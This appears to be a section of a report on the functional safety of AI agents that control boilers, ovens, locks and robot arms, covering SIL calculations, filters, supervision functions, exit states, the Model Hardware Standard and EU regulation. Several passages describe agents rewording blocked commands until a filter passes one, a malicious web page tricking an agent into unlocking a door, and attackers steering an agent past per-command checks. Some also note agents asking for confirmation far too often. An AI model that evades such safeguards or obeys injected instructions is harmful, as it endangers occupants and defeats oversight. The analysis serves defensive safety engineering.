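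An auditable layer is one that people can check, which may be the hardest condition to meet at home. Suppose a cut-out fails dangerously once in 50 years on average. If somebody tests it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the cut-out is out of action about 1% of the time. If nobody tests it for ten years, that rises to nearly 10%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, also ties a protection's value to finding hidden failures before it is next needed.

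### How much credit does an ordinary controller get?

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industries, limits what engineers may claim for a control system that doesn't meet a safety standard. IEC (2003) set two limits:

- Engineers can't assume that the control system causes demands through dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years.
- If the control system also acts as a protection layer, they must credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of less than 10.

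The 2016 edition keeps the limit on failures and allows a factor of exactly 10. Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, explains that 10⁻⁵ an hour is the lower limit of SIL 1 performance, so anyone who claims a better rate is in effect claiming a SIL without having done the work a SIL requires.

Marszal concedes that the limit is pessimistic. It implies that a plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than most plants have. He defends it partly because companies often change ordinary control systems without the formal checks they apply to safety systems. That argument is even stronger for a household agent, whose model may change without notice.

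These limits aren't binding on boiler manufacturers, but they are a reasonable starting point for a home. For a thermostat, engineers who follow them have to assume a higher failure rate than they probably expect. For an agent, the limit on the failure rate may not matter, because the fuel-storage guidance lets engineers assume a rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour and forbids only a lower one.

### The boiler calculation

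The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent replaces the thermostat and switches the burner directly. It sends 200 commands a day, and 1 in 10,000 would boil the water if the cut-out didn't act.

demands per year = 200 × 365 × 0.0001 = 7.3

A conventional controller would cause about 0.1 demands a year, the figure that Marszal says most companies use. If the household tolerates one burst in 1,000 years, the cut-out behind that controller needs a PFDavg of 0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01, which is SIL 1.

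With 7.3 demands a year, the cut-out is in high demand mode, where bursts happen about as often as the cut-out fails. It can therefore fail no more than once in 1,000 years. This is a PFH of 0.001 ÷ 8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which falls in SIL 2.

The owner could also put a filter between the agent and the boiler to block hazardous commands. The table shows the requirement for the cut-out with and without the filter, at two tolerable accident rates.

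| What controls the burner | Demands per year | Cut-out needed for one accident in 1,000 years | Cut-out needed for one accident in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | PFDavg 10⁻² (SIL 1) | PFDavg 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |
| Agent | 7.3 | PFH 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ (SIL 2) | PFH 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ (SIL 4) |
| Agent with a filter that stops 9 in 10 | 0.73 | PFDavg 1.4 × 10⁻³ (SIL 2) | PFDavg 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ (SIL 4) |
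| Agent with a filter that stops 99 in 100 | 0.073 | PFDavg 1.4 × 10⁻² (SIL 1) | PFDavg 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |

A cut-out that is good enough for a boiler controlled by a thermostat may not be good enough for the same boiler controlled by an agent. With a conventional controller, the cut-out that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year keeps bursts to one in 1,000 years. With the agent, a hazardous command usually comes after the cut-out has failed but before the next test, so the boiler would burst about once in 60 years.

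The filter that stops nine in ten hazardous commands, the most that IEC 61511 lets developers claim for ordinary software, doesn't lower the required SIL. The filter that stops 99 in 100 does, but its developers have to build it to a safety standard because a risk reduction factor of 100 is itself a SIL 1 claim.

Even that row slightly understates the demand rate, because it counts only the agent's mistakes, and the relay and temperature sensor can also fail. If their failures add 0.1 demands a year, the total is 0.173 and the cut-out needs a PFDavg of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is SIL 2 again. As in Chambers's tank, each cause by itself would require only SIL 1.

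Nobody knows the agent's exact error rate, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At the more lenient target, any rate above 0.1 demands a year gives SIL 2, whether the agent makes one hazardous mistake in five years or one a week. The rough estimate from benchmark scores, 0.2 to 1.2 hazardous commands a year per device, would also give SIL 2.

The tolerable rate matters much more. The fuel-storage guidance treats an accident that could kill one person as broadly acceptable if its frequency is below 10⁻⁵ a year. Between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. One accident in 1,000 years, or 10⁻³ a year, is a plausible target for a flooded kitchen but is therefore too frequent for a fatal scald. Across a million homes, that rate would mean 1,000 accidents a year.

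The stricter target leads to SIL 4, which is unrealistic for a household cut-out. IEC notes that even process plants rarely need a single SIL 4 function and should avoid one where reasonably practicable by making the process safer or adding layers of protection. For the boiler, the extra layer could be a mechanical relief valve. If the valve fails on one demand in 100, the cut-out can fail once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100,000, and SIL 2 is enough. This assumes that somebody repairs the cut-out the first time the valve opens, and that the two don't fail for the same reason, as they might if limescale coated the cut-out's sensor and jammed the valve.

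### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each layer fails independently of the agent and of the other layers. Agents can violate this condition in several ways.

An agent may try again after a filter blocks its command, as GPT-5.1 often did in *SimuHome* after an error message. Suppose a filter misses one hazardous command in ten, and the agent rewords a blocked command up to ten times in total. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The filter then reduces demands by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 10. For a filter that misses one in 100, the probability is about 10%, so the reduction falls from a factor of 100 to about 10.

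A filter with fixed rules treats identical commands the same way, but the agent can still change the command and try again. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends limiting the command rate, which would at least slow these attempts.

Using one model as both agent and filter is a more serious problem. Suppose the filter catches 99 in 100 hazardous commands when its errors are unrelated to the agent's, but a fifth of the agent's mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both share. The filter misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

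0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

The agent's 7.3 hazardous commands a year fall to 1.5 instead of 0.073. To get close to a 100-fold reduction, the two would have to share well under 1% of the agent's mistakes, which would be hard to show for two copies of the same model.

Process engineers have a similar rule for hardware. According to a note in IEC 61511, which Marszal reads out in another episode of his Kenexis podcast, a backup controller waiting to take over isn't independent of the main one, because they share parts, firmware and undetected failures. An agent that checks its own work doesn't add a layer of protection either. The fuel-storage guidance counts reminders and other aids that rely on the same operator as part of that operator's reliability.

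Protection layers that look separate can also depend on the same home computer. Suppose the agent's commands, the filter and an alert to the owner's phone all pass through one Home Assistant machine. Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, if the control system caused the problem, engineers can credit only one protection layer that runs through it, so they could count the filter or the alert but not both. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends interlocks that keep working if the model, the network or the software that coordinates the agent fails. A cut-out inside the boiler meets this condition.

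An attacker who controls the agent can undermine the calculation by choosing commands that the filter misses. Koelemij describes an attack that makes small changes, each plausible, that together bring a plant close to danger while the AI seems to work normally. A filter that judges each command separately might allow all of them. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires a separate security risk assessment for deliberate attacks.

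A mechanical cut-out with no network connection holds up much better against an attacker, who can send more hazardous commands but can't make the cut-out more likely to fail, except by wearing it out. The risk of extra commands is also a good reason to design for frequent demands from the start. When engineers use the hourly failure rates, IEC forbids them to take the demand rate into account, so the requirement is the same whether there are seven hazardous commands a year or 700.

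Wear sets some limit on how often a safety system can be triggered. Wiggins and Hume, in *Artificial Intelligence and Functional Safety*, advise engineers to ask how often an AI may hand over to the safety system, and whether it could overwhelm that system. The boiler's lockout helps because it keeps the boiler off until somebody presses the reset button. But a family that has to press it seven times a year may stop looking for the cause.

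### Can an agent reduce the demands?

An agent could also prevent some demands on the safety system by acting early. Marszal describes an ordinary controller doing this in an industrial furnace, where liquid flows through tubes above a flame. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst, so a safety system cuts off the fuel. Restarting the furnace is slow and expensive, so some companies have the controller turn the flame down to a minimum before the safety system has to act. They can credit this with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10 if they document it, test it and keep it independent of whatever caused the low flow.

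An agent could also reduce demands on the cut-out of a boiler that still has its thermostat. If the thermostat fails once in ten years and the agent turns the burner down in time nine times out of ten, demands on the cut-out fall from 0.1 to 0.01 a year. A PFDavg of 0.1, which is too weak to count as SIL 1, would then be enough to meet the more lenient target.

However, the agent's own mistakes can easily cancel this benefit. The agent prevents 0.09 demands a year. If 1 in 10,000 of its commands is hazardous, it would cause as many demands as it prevents by sending only 900 commands a year, or about two and a half a day. The solution is to let it turn the burner down but never up. Its mistakes then couldn't boil the water, though they could still leave a frail person in a cold house.

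The agent also has to act quickly enough, because delayed commands can undermine even correct decisions (*Physical AI*, 2026). An agent that responds as slowly as GPT-5.1 did to indirect requests in *SimuHome* should get no credit as protection against a fault that boils the water in one minute.

An agent that prevents most of the demands on a cut-out does not by itself justify fitting a cheaper one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text puts AI that clearly adds risk reduction in usage level C, outside the safety function, but only if its failure isn't critical to the acceptable level of risk. If the cheaper cut-out is safe only while the agent works, the agent's failure is critical and level C no longer applies.

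A more cautious design keeps the protection as strong as it would be without the AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the prediction to operators. A conventional emergency shutdown works independently of the prediction, so a fault in the AI doesn't disable the shutdown.

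An agent that acts early can also hide the problem it is correcting. If it turns the burner down every time a broken thermostat lets the water get too hot, the house stays comfortable and nobody calls an engineer. When the broadband fails, the agent can no longer turn the burner down, and the only protection left is a cut-out that may not have been tested in years. The fuel-storage guidance warns about operators who come to rely on software meant only to assist them.

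## Which safeguards keep an agent's commands within safe limits?

The boiler calculation represented each layer of protection only by its failure rate. Safeguards also differ in what they can detect, so one that reliably prevents boiling water may do nothing about a towel in the oven. The table lists six safeguards, ordered from the actuator outwards to the people who supervise the agent.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What it decides | What it can stop | What gets past it |
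|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit or hard-wired cut-out | A physical quantity, such as water temperature | Whether the quantity is too high | Boiling water, whatever caused it | Any hazard it doesn't measure |
| Supervision function | The agent's command, and sometimes sensor readings | Whether to pass, change or reject the command | An oven setting of 400°C | 200°C with a towel inside |
| Backup controller | The state of the equipment | Which controller is in charge | A robot arm moving too fast towards a wall | Trouble it detects too late |
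| Plan check | The request, the plan and a description of the scene | Whether the agent may start | A plan to microwave a metal bowl | Objects missing from the description |
| Fixed program | Sensor readings | Which of its tested steps to run | Improvised commands | Situations nobody tested |
| Human confirmation | A description of the command | Yes or no | An unexpected request to unlock the door | Mistakes that a tired person overlooks |

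### Physical limits

A cut-out wired into the boiler responds to the water and never receives the agent's command, so it works the same way whatever caused the agent's mistake.

Other physical limits need no sensor, such as steel stops that can keep a robot arm from swinging over the technician's bench. On the stairs, a second light with its own motion sensor and no network connection would light the way for anyone using them, even if the agent turned off the lamp.

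Robot makers already rely on low-level safeguards that the agent cannot reach. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes a trial in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 discovered four robot arms and got them to pass loads to one another, while the company's own safety system kept control at a lower level. The company warns that an agent with free access to a machine's lowest levels would destroy the safety compliance that a factory depends on. Researchers at Duke and Maryland face a harder problem because they want an agent to write its own low-level code for trapped-ion experiments. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* describes the control system they propose, which includes a hardware safety gate.

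A physical limit is the same in every situation, so it can allow actions that are unsafe in some of them. An oven's cut-out, for example, has to allow for the hottest recipe, which is hot enough to melt a plastic tray.

### Supervision functions

A supervision function is a non-AI function that limits the agent's output to a range known to be safe. The simplest version in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text calculates an acceptable range for the current inputs and keeps the AI's output within it. Engineers sometimes call this a safety cage.

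When a command falls outside the range, the function can either clip it to the nearest allowed value or reject it. Clipping is better for small excesses, such as a robot arm speed that is slightly too high, and rejecting is better for values that make no sense. For example, an agent might read an American recipe and send 400, meaning Fahrenheit, to an oven that works in Celsius and goes up to 250°C. The right setting is about 200°C, but clipping would set the oven to its hottest, while rejecting the command would leave it off. The function should also count attempts, since an agent may reword a rejected command until something gets through.

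Some rules need information beyond the command. For example, a front door lock could be set to reject the agent's unlock commands between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. unless the smoke alarm is sounding. That would stop a malicious web page from tricking the agent into letting a burglar in at night. It would also shut out a teenager who comes home at midnight without a key, and if that happened more than once, somebody would probably turn the rule off.

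Tight limits make an agent less useful. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, simple limits can restrict an AI so much that it behaves like the limiter itself. An agent that may only choose room temperatures between 19°C and 20°C is very safe, but an ordinary thermostat would do nearly the same job.

### Why fixed limits fail for things that move

A thermostat setting can be safe or unsafe by itself, but whether a command to equipment with momentum is safe depends on what the equipment is already doing, and it takes time to respond.

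A small fixed-wing drone, for example, stays up only while air flows over its wings fast enough. If its nose is too high for its speed, the airflow breaks away from the wings and the drone stalls, losing much of its lift and dropping. Suppose a supervision function limits the nose to 15° above the horizon. With plenty of power, the drone can climb normally at 15°. With too little power, it slows down and eventually stalls, even though every command stayed within the limit. A limit of 3° would make a stall much less likely, but the drone might not climb steeply enough to clear nearby trees.

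For the robot arm, an engineer can write the problem as an equation. An arm moving at speed v travels for a reaction time t before it starts to brake, then slows at a rate a:

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ 2a

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the arm needs 11 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, 35 cm from 1 m/s and 1.2 m from 2 m/s. A fixed rule to stay 35 cm away from the technician would be far too weak at 2 m/s and stricter than necessary at 0.5 m/s.

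A better supervision function checks position and speed together. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text recommends control barrier functions, a method from control theory. Engineers work out a set of states in which the equipment can stay safe even under a limited worst-case command. For the arm, this set contains every combination of position and speed from which it can still stop in time. The function intervenes before a command takes the arm out of the set.

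This guarantee is only as reliable as the engineers' model of the equipment. The equation above is wrong if the arm is carrying a heavy load and can brake at only 1 m/s². Many household hazards, such as something left in an oven, have no such model.

### Switching to a simple controller

Keeping equipment inside a safe set doesn't bring it back towards the middle. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text therefore suggests switching to a conventional controller at the edge of the set to steady the equipment. Engineers call this a Simplex design. It combines a complex controller that normally runs the equipment, a simple one that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The simple controller can be slow and wasteful because it only has to keep the equipment safe.

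The switch to the backup has to happen while recovery is still possible. Suppose a stalled drone needs 30 metres of height to lower its nose and regain speed. If the backup takes over at 20 metres, the drone will crash even if the backup does everything correctly. The boiler also needs a margin, because hot metal keeps heating the water after the burner stops. If the water usually rises another 6°C, a backup that waits until 96°C is too late to keep it below boiling.

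For an agent, the physical state is a better trigger for the switch than unfamiliar inputs or the AI's own confidence. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text notes that simple range checks are unlikely to detect inputs unlike those in the AI's training. Relying on the AI's confidence is risky because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. A switch triggered by water temperature can work without identifying why the agent was wrong.

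The natural backup for home heating is the thermostat the agent replaced. If the agent lets the house get too hot or too cold, the thermostat could take over and keep control until a person hands it back to the agent. If control returned automatically, the agent could keep repeating the same mistake. For an oven, the backup can be switching it off. A door lock is harder to back up because a simple controller can't identify who is outside.

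### Who writes the limits, and who enforces them?

All these designs depend on someone setting the right limits. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for letting agents operate physical devices. It began as a collaboration with HHMI Janelia, a biology research campus, and works with models from any company. As of 20 November, Anthropic's announcement still described MHS as a preview, with an open-source release to follow.

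MHS puts a standard driver between the agent and each device.

1. The driver offers simple commands to read a value, such as "get temperature", or write one, such as "set temperature".
2. Users describe the device in ordinary language, including facts that its software doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. They can write these descriptions, called tags, themselves or let an agent interview them.
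3. The driver turns the tags into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.
4. The agent reads the file and operates the device through the Model Context Protocol, typed commands or code.

MHS is a clear improvement on a general command like HassTurnOn, which carries no information about hazard. *Holding the Light* (2026), by QuEra, a quantum computer company in the MHS preview, explains that MHS enforces a device's limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. Universal Robots, also in the preview, describes the MHS limits as an extra layer on top of the robot's own safety system. They can stop the agent earlier, so the safety system has to act less often.

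The two accounts are compatible because the driver reduces demands and the machine's own protection handles the rest. Both companies also write that agents operate within the limits "by default", which leaves open who can change the default. A person might have a good reason to change a limit, but an agent shouldn't be able to.

Outsiders can't yet check these claims. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilots from late August, notes that the specification, its conformance tests and any written security model were not public. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) adds that the announcement doesn't cover authentication, permissions, activity logs or protection of the driver against tampering. Tampering is especially serious because someone who alters the driver could remove the limits while the file given to the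 agent still lists them.

The best published evidence that the protections work comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras. They then created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the protections blocked all six before anything moved. The researchers tested the right thing, but six successes are few. Even if they were independent trials of one protection, they would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

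### Can a sentence become a safety function?

The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles performs a safety function. That is correct if the limit guards against a particular hazardous event. For example, keeping the arm below 0.25 m/s so that it can't crush a hand is a safety function.

It is harder to establish whether that function is reliable. The owner may leave out something that seems too obvious to mention. The software may turn "keep it slow near people" into the wrong speed limit, or into no limit at all. The driver may have a bug that lets through a command it should block. Anyone claiming a SIL for the function would need evidence about all three possible failures.

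The best argument in favour is that it doesn't matter where a limit came from once people have checked it. A reference file can be short, so an engineer could compare every number with the machine's manual, freeze the file, and send commands just above and below each limit. She would do much the same with a junior colleague's draft. The driver that enforces the file would still have to meet a functional safety standard, but it is ordinary software and could in principle meet one.

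Without those checks, limits that software generates from ordinary language shouldn't count as a safety function. The interview adds a risk if the same model asks the questions and later runs the arm. If the model wrongly treats the arm as light, the error will affect both the limit and the commands the limit is supposed to catch. Laboratories in the preview can reasonably treat MHS limits as part of the ordinary control system, where the limits get some credit under IEC 61511 but not a SIL.

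Even perfect limits don't prevent every mistake. The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a test that measures protein in a sample. Viscous samples form bubbles, which cause errors. As noze describes it, Claude responded by retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Each attempt could be well within the machine's limits. The researchers had to explain that the cause was physical, and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run.

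The mistake there spoiled a sample. An agent that kept resetting a locked-out boiler would be making the same kind of mistake, with a much worse outcome. A rule that allowed one retry and then required the agent to call a person would limit the harm in both cases, even if the agent didn't understand what had caused the problem.

### Checks on the plan before execution

A supervision function usually evaluates one command at a time, while a check before execution can take into account the whole request, who is in the room and what the agent intends to do.

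*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a check of this kind for household robots.

1. A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and the person being served. It also lists missing facts, such as what is in a bottle.
2. The system matches each hazard to a template from a library that people wrote, based on a safety standard for personal care robots.
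3. A program with fixed rules decides. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It asks a person if an important fact is missing or a hazard matches no template. Otherwise it authorises the command.
4. The templates become a "task safety contract". This contains conditions that must always hold, conditions that must hold before particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot immediately.
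5. Before the robot moves, software works through the plan step by step and checks it against the contract.
6. The system keeps checking while the robot works, and halts it if anything violates the contract.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three steps by comparing SafeGate with two language models that judged the commands directly and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that check plans against safety rules.

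| System | Unsafe commands accepted, out of 100 | Safe commands accepted, out of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, using GPT-4o | 0 | 77 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 10 |
| SELP, using GPT-4o | 26 | 71 |
| RoboGuard, using GPT-4o | 39 | 62 |

The comparison with GPT-4o alone is the most informative, because SafeGate used the same model and neither accepted any unsafe commands. SafeGate's templates and fixed rules made it more useful by allowing it to accept 34 more safe commands.

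No misses in 100 tests puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 3% by the rule of three, if real commands resemble those in the test. They may not, because Obi and colleagues assembled the test commands and also wrote the first templates, which may therefore match those commands unusually well. The fixed rules also act only on hazards that the language model has already listed, so if the model misses the towel, the program will authorise use of the oven.

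SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard let 28 through. The test included no safe tasks, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well. The trials with a real robot produced only qualitative results.

SafeGate is less convincing on ambiguous commands. It asked for clarification on only 28.3% of them, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone. When it finds a hazard outside its library, it asks the user to write a new template. A robotics researcher could do that well, but it's a lot to expect of an ordinary user.

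### Agent-written programs that run without the agent

An agent can also write an ordinary program in advance, which people test before it runs the equipment without the agent. The program doesn't change when a supplier replaces the model, and engineers can inspect it line by line. It also doesn't read web pages, so it can't follow instructions on them.

The most detailed example is a pilot at QuEra, whose quantum computers use lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. Vibration or a change in temperature can make a laser jump to the wrong frequency, where it may look stable. An expert needs five to ten minutes to bring it back, and has sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. Four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing a recovery program, but it handled only the faults they had thought of and, according to noze, worked 58% of the time.

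QuEra then gave Claude the problem, along with MHS and a test laser. Claude proposed a change, tried it on the laser, read the result and tried again, for hundreds of rounds, including overnight. The final program reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and runs the matching recovery. It reports success only if a separate measurement confirms the frequency.

In the final test, the program ran without the agent and recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, usually within six seconds and always within about 14. In the other five, it correctly reported that it had failed. The laser also jumped by itself 43 times during the pilot and recovered every time.

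These are excellent results for a laser. If recovery were a safety function, five failures in 700 would put the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 1.5%, which meets SIL 1 but not SIL 2. This bound is rough because all five failures came from one condition of the test equipment.

The success depended on a test laser that Claude could disturb thousands of times without hurting anybody. So did Claude's tuning of the laser's twelve feedback settings, a job that still has the AI in the loop. Whenever a setting made the laser lose its lock, the system detected this and restored the previous setting, much as a backup controller would. Restoring an oven's previous setting would not undo the damage from a kitchen fire, so an agent would have to develop a program for the oven in a simulation or on a test bench.

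Testing is essential because agents are much worse at writing rules than at giving simple commands, as the *SMH-Bench* results showed. A household that never checks the heating program its agent wrote may therefore be worse off than one that lets the agent control the heating directly, since an error in the program would also repeat every morning rather than happen once.

A homeowner can do much of the checking for a simple program. "If nobody is home, set the heating to 16°C" is one line that the owner can read and test. The owner might then notice that the program counts phones to decide who is home, so it would treat the house as empty when a grandmother without a phone is there alone.

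### Human confirmation

People can catch mistakes that no limit covers, especially if they know something the agent doesn't, as the Genentech researchers did about bubbles. According to QuEra (2026), its engineers reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof that the program worked. Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist, stopped Claude more than once from pursuing plausible but wrong ideas.

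That shows experts can catch errors, but not how many they miss, because people can count only the mistakes somebody notices. The Air Force supplement's range for human error spans a factor of 100, and a household would probably be near the worse end, or beyond it. An owner asked to approve every command in the boiler example would see a hazardous one about every 50 days, after pressing "yes" roughly 10,000 times, and few people would still be reading the question by then.

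Even an owner who missed only one in ten unsafe commands would do no better than the filter, which stops nine in ten without waking anyone.

Systems that ask too often make the problem worse. In Obi and colleagues' test, GPT-4o on its own asked for clarification on 48.2% of the safe commands. At that rate, a home with 50 safe commands a day would get about 24 unnecessary questions. Confirmation works better if it is rare and asks about something the person can check. For example, a system could ask "Is the oven empty?", which prompts the person to look inside, instead of "Turn on the oven?", which only asks them to repeat what they wanted.

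Waiting for an answer can also waste time or cause damage. noze reports that Claude often paused for approval before actions it considered slightly risky, and some of QuEra's experiments sat idle all night. The team preferred too much caution to too little, which is reasonable for a laser. But if the pipes are about to freeze and the owner is asleep, waiting is dangerous. Somebody should therefore decide in advance what the agent does when nobody replies, such as leaving the oven off but turning the heating on.

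### Why "stop" is not always safe

The same decision is needed when an agent loses its connection or its permission halfway through a task. SafeGate's monitor halts the robot and then blocks every further action. This prevents the agent from overriding the halt, but it could leave the robot holding a hot pan over a child.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. Engineers should therefore define approved exit states for each robot, which determine what it does when somebody withdraws its authorisation. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard, because an action may be safe but no longer permitted. For example, a manager might revoke an agent's access while the robot arm it controls is carrying a flask correctly. The arm could comply by dropping the flask or by putting it down first,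 so the exit state should specify which.

Industry already has several ways to define exits:

- PackML, a standard set of machine states that began in packaging, separates an orderly stop from an immediate abort.
- ISA-88, a standard for making products in batches, also lets a process hold at a suitable point and resume later.
- Many valves have a fail position, usually set by a spring, that they move to when they lose power or air pressure. A fuel valve normally fails closed, while a cooling-water valve may fail open.
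- Robots have a protective stop. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, gives a definition from the robot safety standard ISO 10218. The robot stops moving but keeps its place in the program, so that it can restart easily.

Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check that these existing exits cover every case, because their designers may not have considered an agent that loses permission partway through a job.

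Here are reasonable exit states for the five devices.

| Device | When the agent loses its connection or permission | Why not simply stop or switch off? |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Stay as it is, with the wall switch working | Somebody may be on the stairs |
| Door lock | Lock after a few minutes, with the inside handle always working | The agent may have just unlocked it for a visitor |
| Oven | Switch off | Off is the right exit |
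| Gas boiler | Return to an ordinary thermostat at a modest temperature | The pipes or a frail person may get too cold |
| Robot arm | Put the load down at the nearest safe place, then stop | The arm may be holding acid above somebody's hand |

The arm still needs an immediate stop for emergencies. If a hand enters its path, it shouldn't finish putting down the flask first.

If the connection is lost, the instruction to exit can't reach the device. Engineers therefore use a watchdog timer on the device, which starts the exit if no message arrives within a set time. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s could travel a metre before a two-second timer ran out, so it needs a much shorter one. A boiler's timer can and should allow several minutes, so that brief broadband faults don't take the heating out of the agent's control.

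Exit states also have to be stored in the device or a controller beside it, because the device can't retrieve them from the agent once the connection is lost.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing a plan by withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's response with the approved exit. Engineers should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator and who approved the exit. Random timing helps because people tend to test at easy moments, such as before the arm picks up the flask or after it has put it down, rather than at the difficult one, when the flask is tilted and half the acid is in the beaker.

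## What do laws and official guidance require?

European Union law will soon require some of these exit states for machines sold in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, for example, a robot arm that loses its network connection must not drop what it is holding, start unexpectedly or become impossible to stop.

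This regulation and the other rules below set duties for products and certain parts of products, but they don't list the actuators an AI agent may command. Depending on the rule, the duties may vary with how bad the harm could be, what job the AI does or what technology it uses.

### Machinery with "self-evolving behaviour"

Of the five devices, the Machinery Regulation mainly concerns the robot arm. It excludes household appliances such as ovens if EU laws on electrical or radio equipment already cover them. It also excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a standard industrial arm probably doesn't qualify just because a laboratory bought it.

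Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. The two that concern AI are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. For that machinery, the outside body must assess only the AI system.

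A second list includes ordinary devices that detect people. According to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers can declare for themselves that these products comply if they fully apply official standards covering all the relevant requirements. Suppose one company sells a light curtain that stops a robot arm when a hand breaks a beam, and another sells a camera that does the same job using a trained model. Both protect against crushed hands, but only the camera may automatically need an outside assessment.

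Which machine learning components the regulation covers depends on what "self-evolving" means, and the regulation doesn't define it. Intertek (2025) describes a narrow reading, which covers only AI that keeps learning in use, and a broad one, which also covers models that finished learning before sale. The broad reading would include most machine learning components.

The wording favours the narrow reading, because manufacturers have to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which makes little sense for a frozen model. But the broad reading fits the law's purpose better. Categories are put on the stricter list partly because it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology, and much of that uncertainty also applies to a frozen neural network. The Commission's guide may settle the question, but IBF Solutions describes the published chapters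 as drafts that could still change.

On either reading, an agent that only moves racks and pours liquids is in neither AI category, because it doesn't ensure a safety function. The regulation's general duties still apply to the arm it controls:

- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Connecting another device to the machine, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
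- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

The duty on connected devices is the most useful, since an agent usually connects to the arm remotely. But the duty applies to the arm's manufacturer, not the company that supplies the agent.

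A laboratory that connects an agent to a robot arm it already owns may also take on a manufacturer's duties. Under the regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a change professionally counts as the manufacturer. This could apply to a laboratory that had to add a new guard and rework the arm's safety controls because of the agent.

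The Next Web suggests that someone who writes an agent's safety limits in a Model Hardware Standard file may have written a regulated safety component. This is possible because the definition includes software, but it covers only components placed on the market separately, so a laboratory's file for its own robot arm probably wouldn't qualify. A fixed speed limit doesn't evolve, so it would fall outside the AI categories unless a model could rewrite it during use.

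### The AI Act's test for a safety component

The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other duties. AI in a physical product is high-risk if one of the EU laws listed in the Act requires an outside assessment of the product, and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, keeps two alternative ways for AI to count as a safety component:

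1. Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.
2. Its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

The amendment adds that AI used only for convenience, automation or better performance isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition of a safety component includes danger to property, but this exception mentions only health and safety, so it is less clear how the law treats an agent whose mistake could only flood an empty house.

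The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which came out shortly before the amendment, give examples of safety functions. The table applies some of these examples to the boiler and the robot arm.

| Kind of function | Commission's example | On one of the five devices |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detecting that safety-related parts are worn | AI that checks a boiler's flame sensor for wear |
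| Prevention | Blocking start-up after abnormal behaviour | AI that stops the burner from restarting after it overheats |
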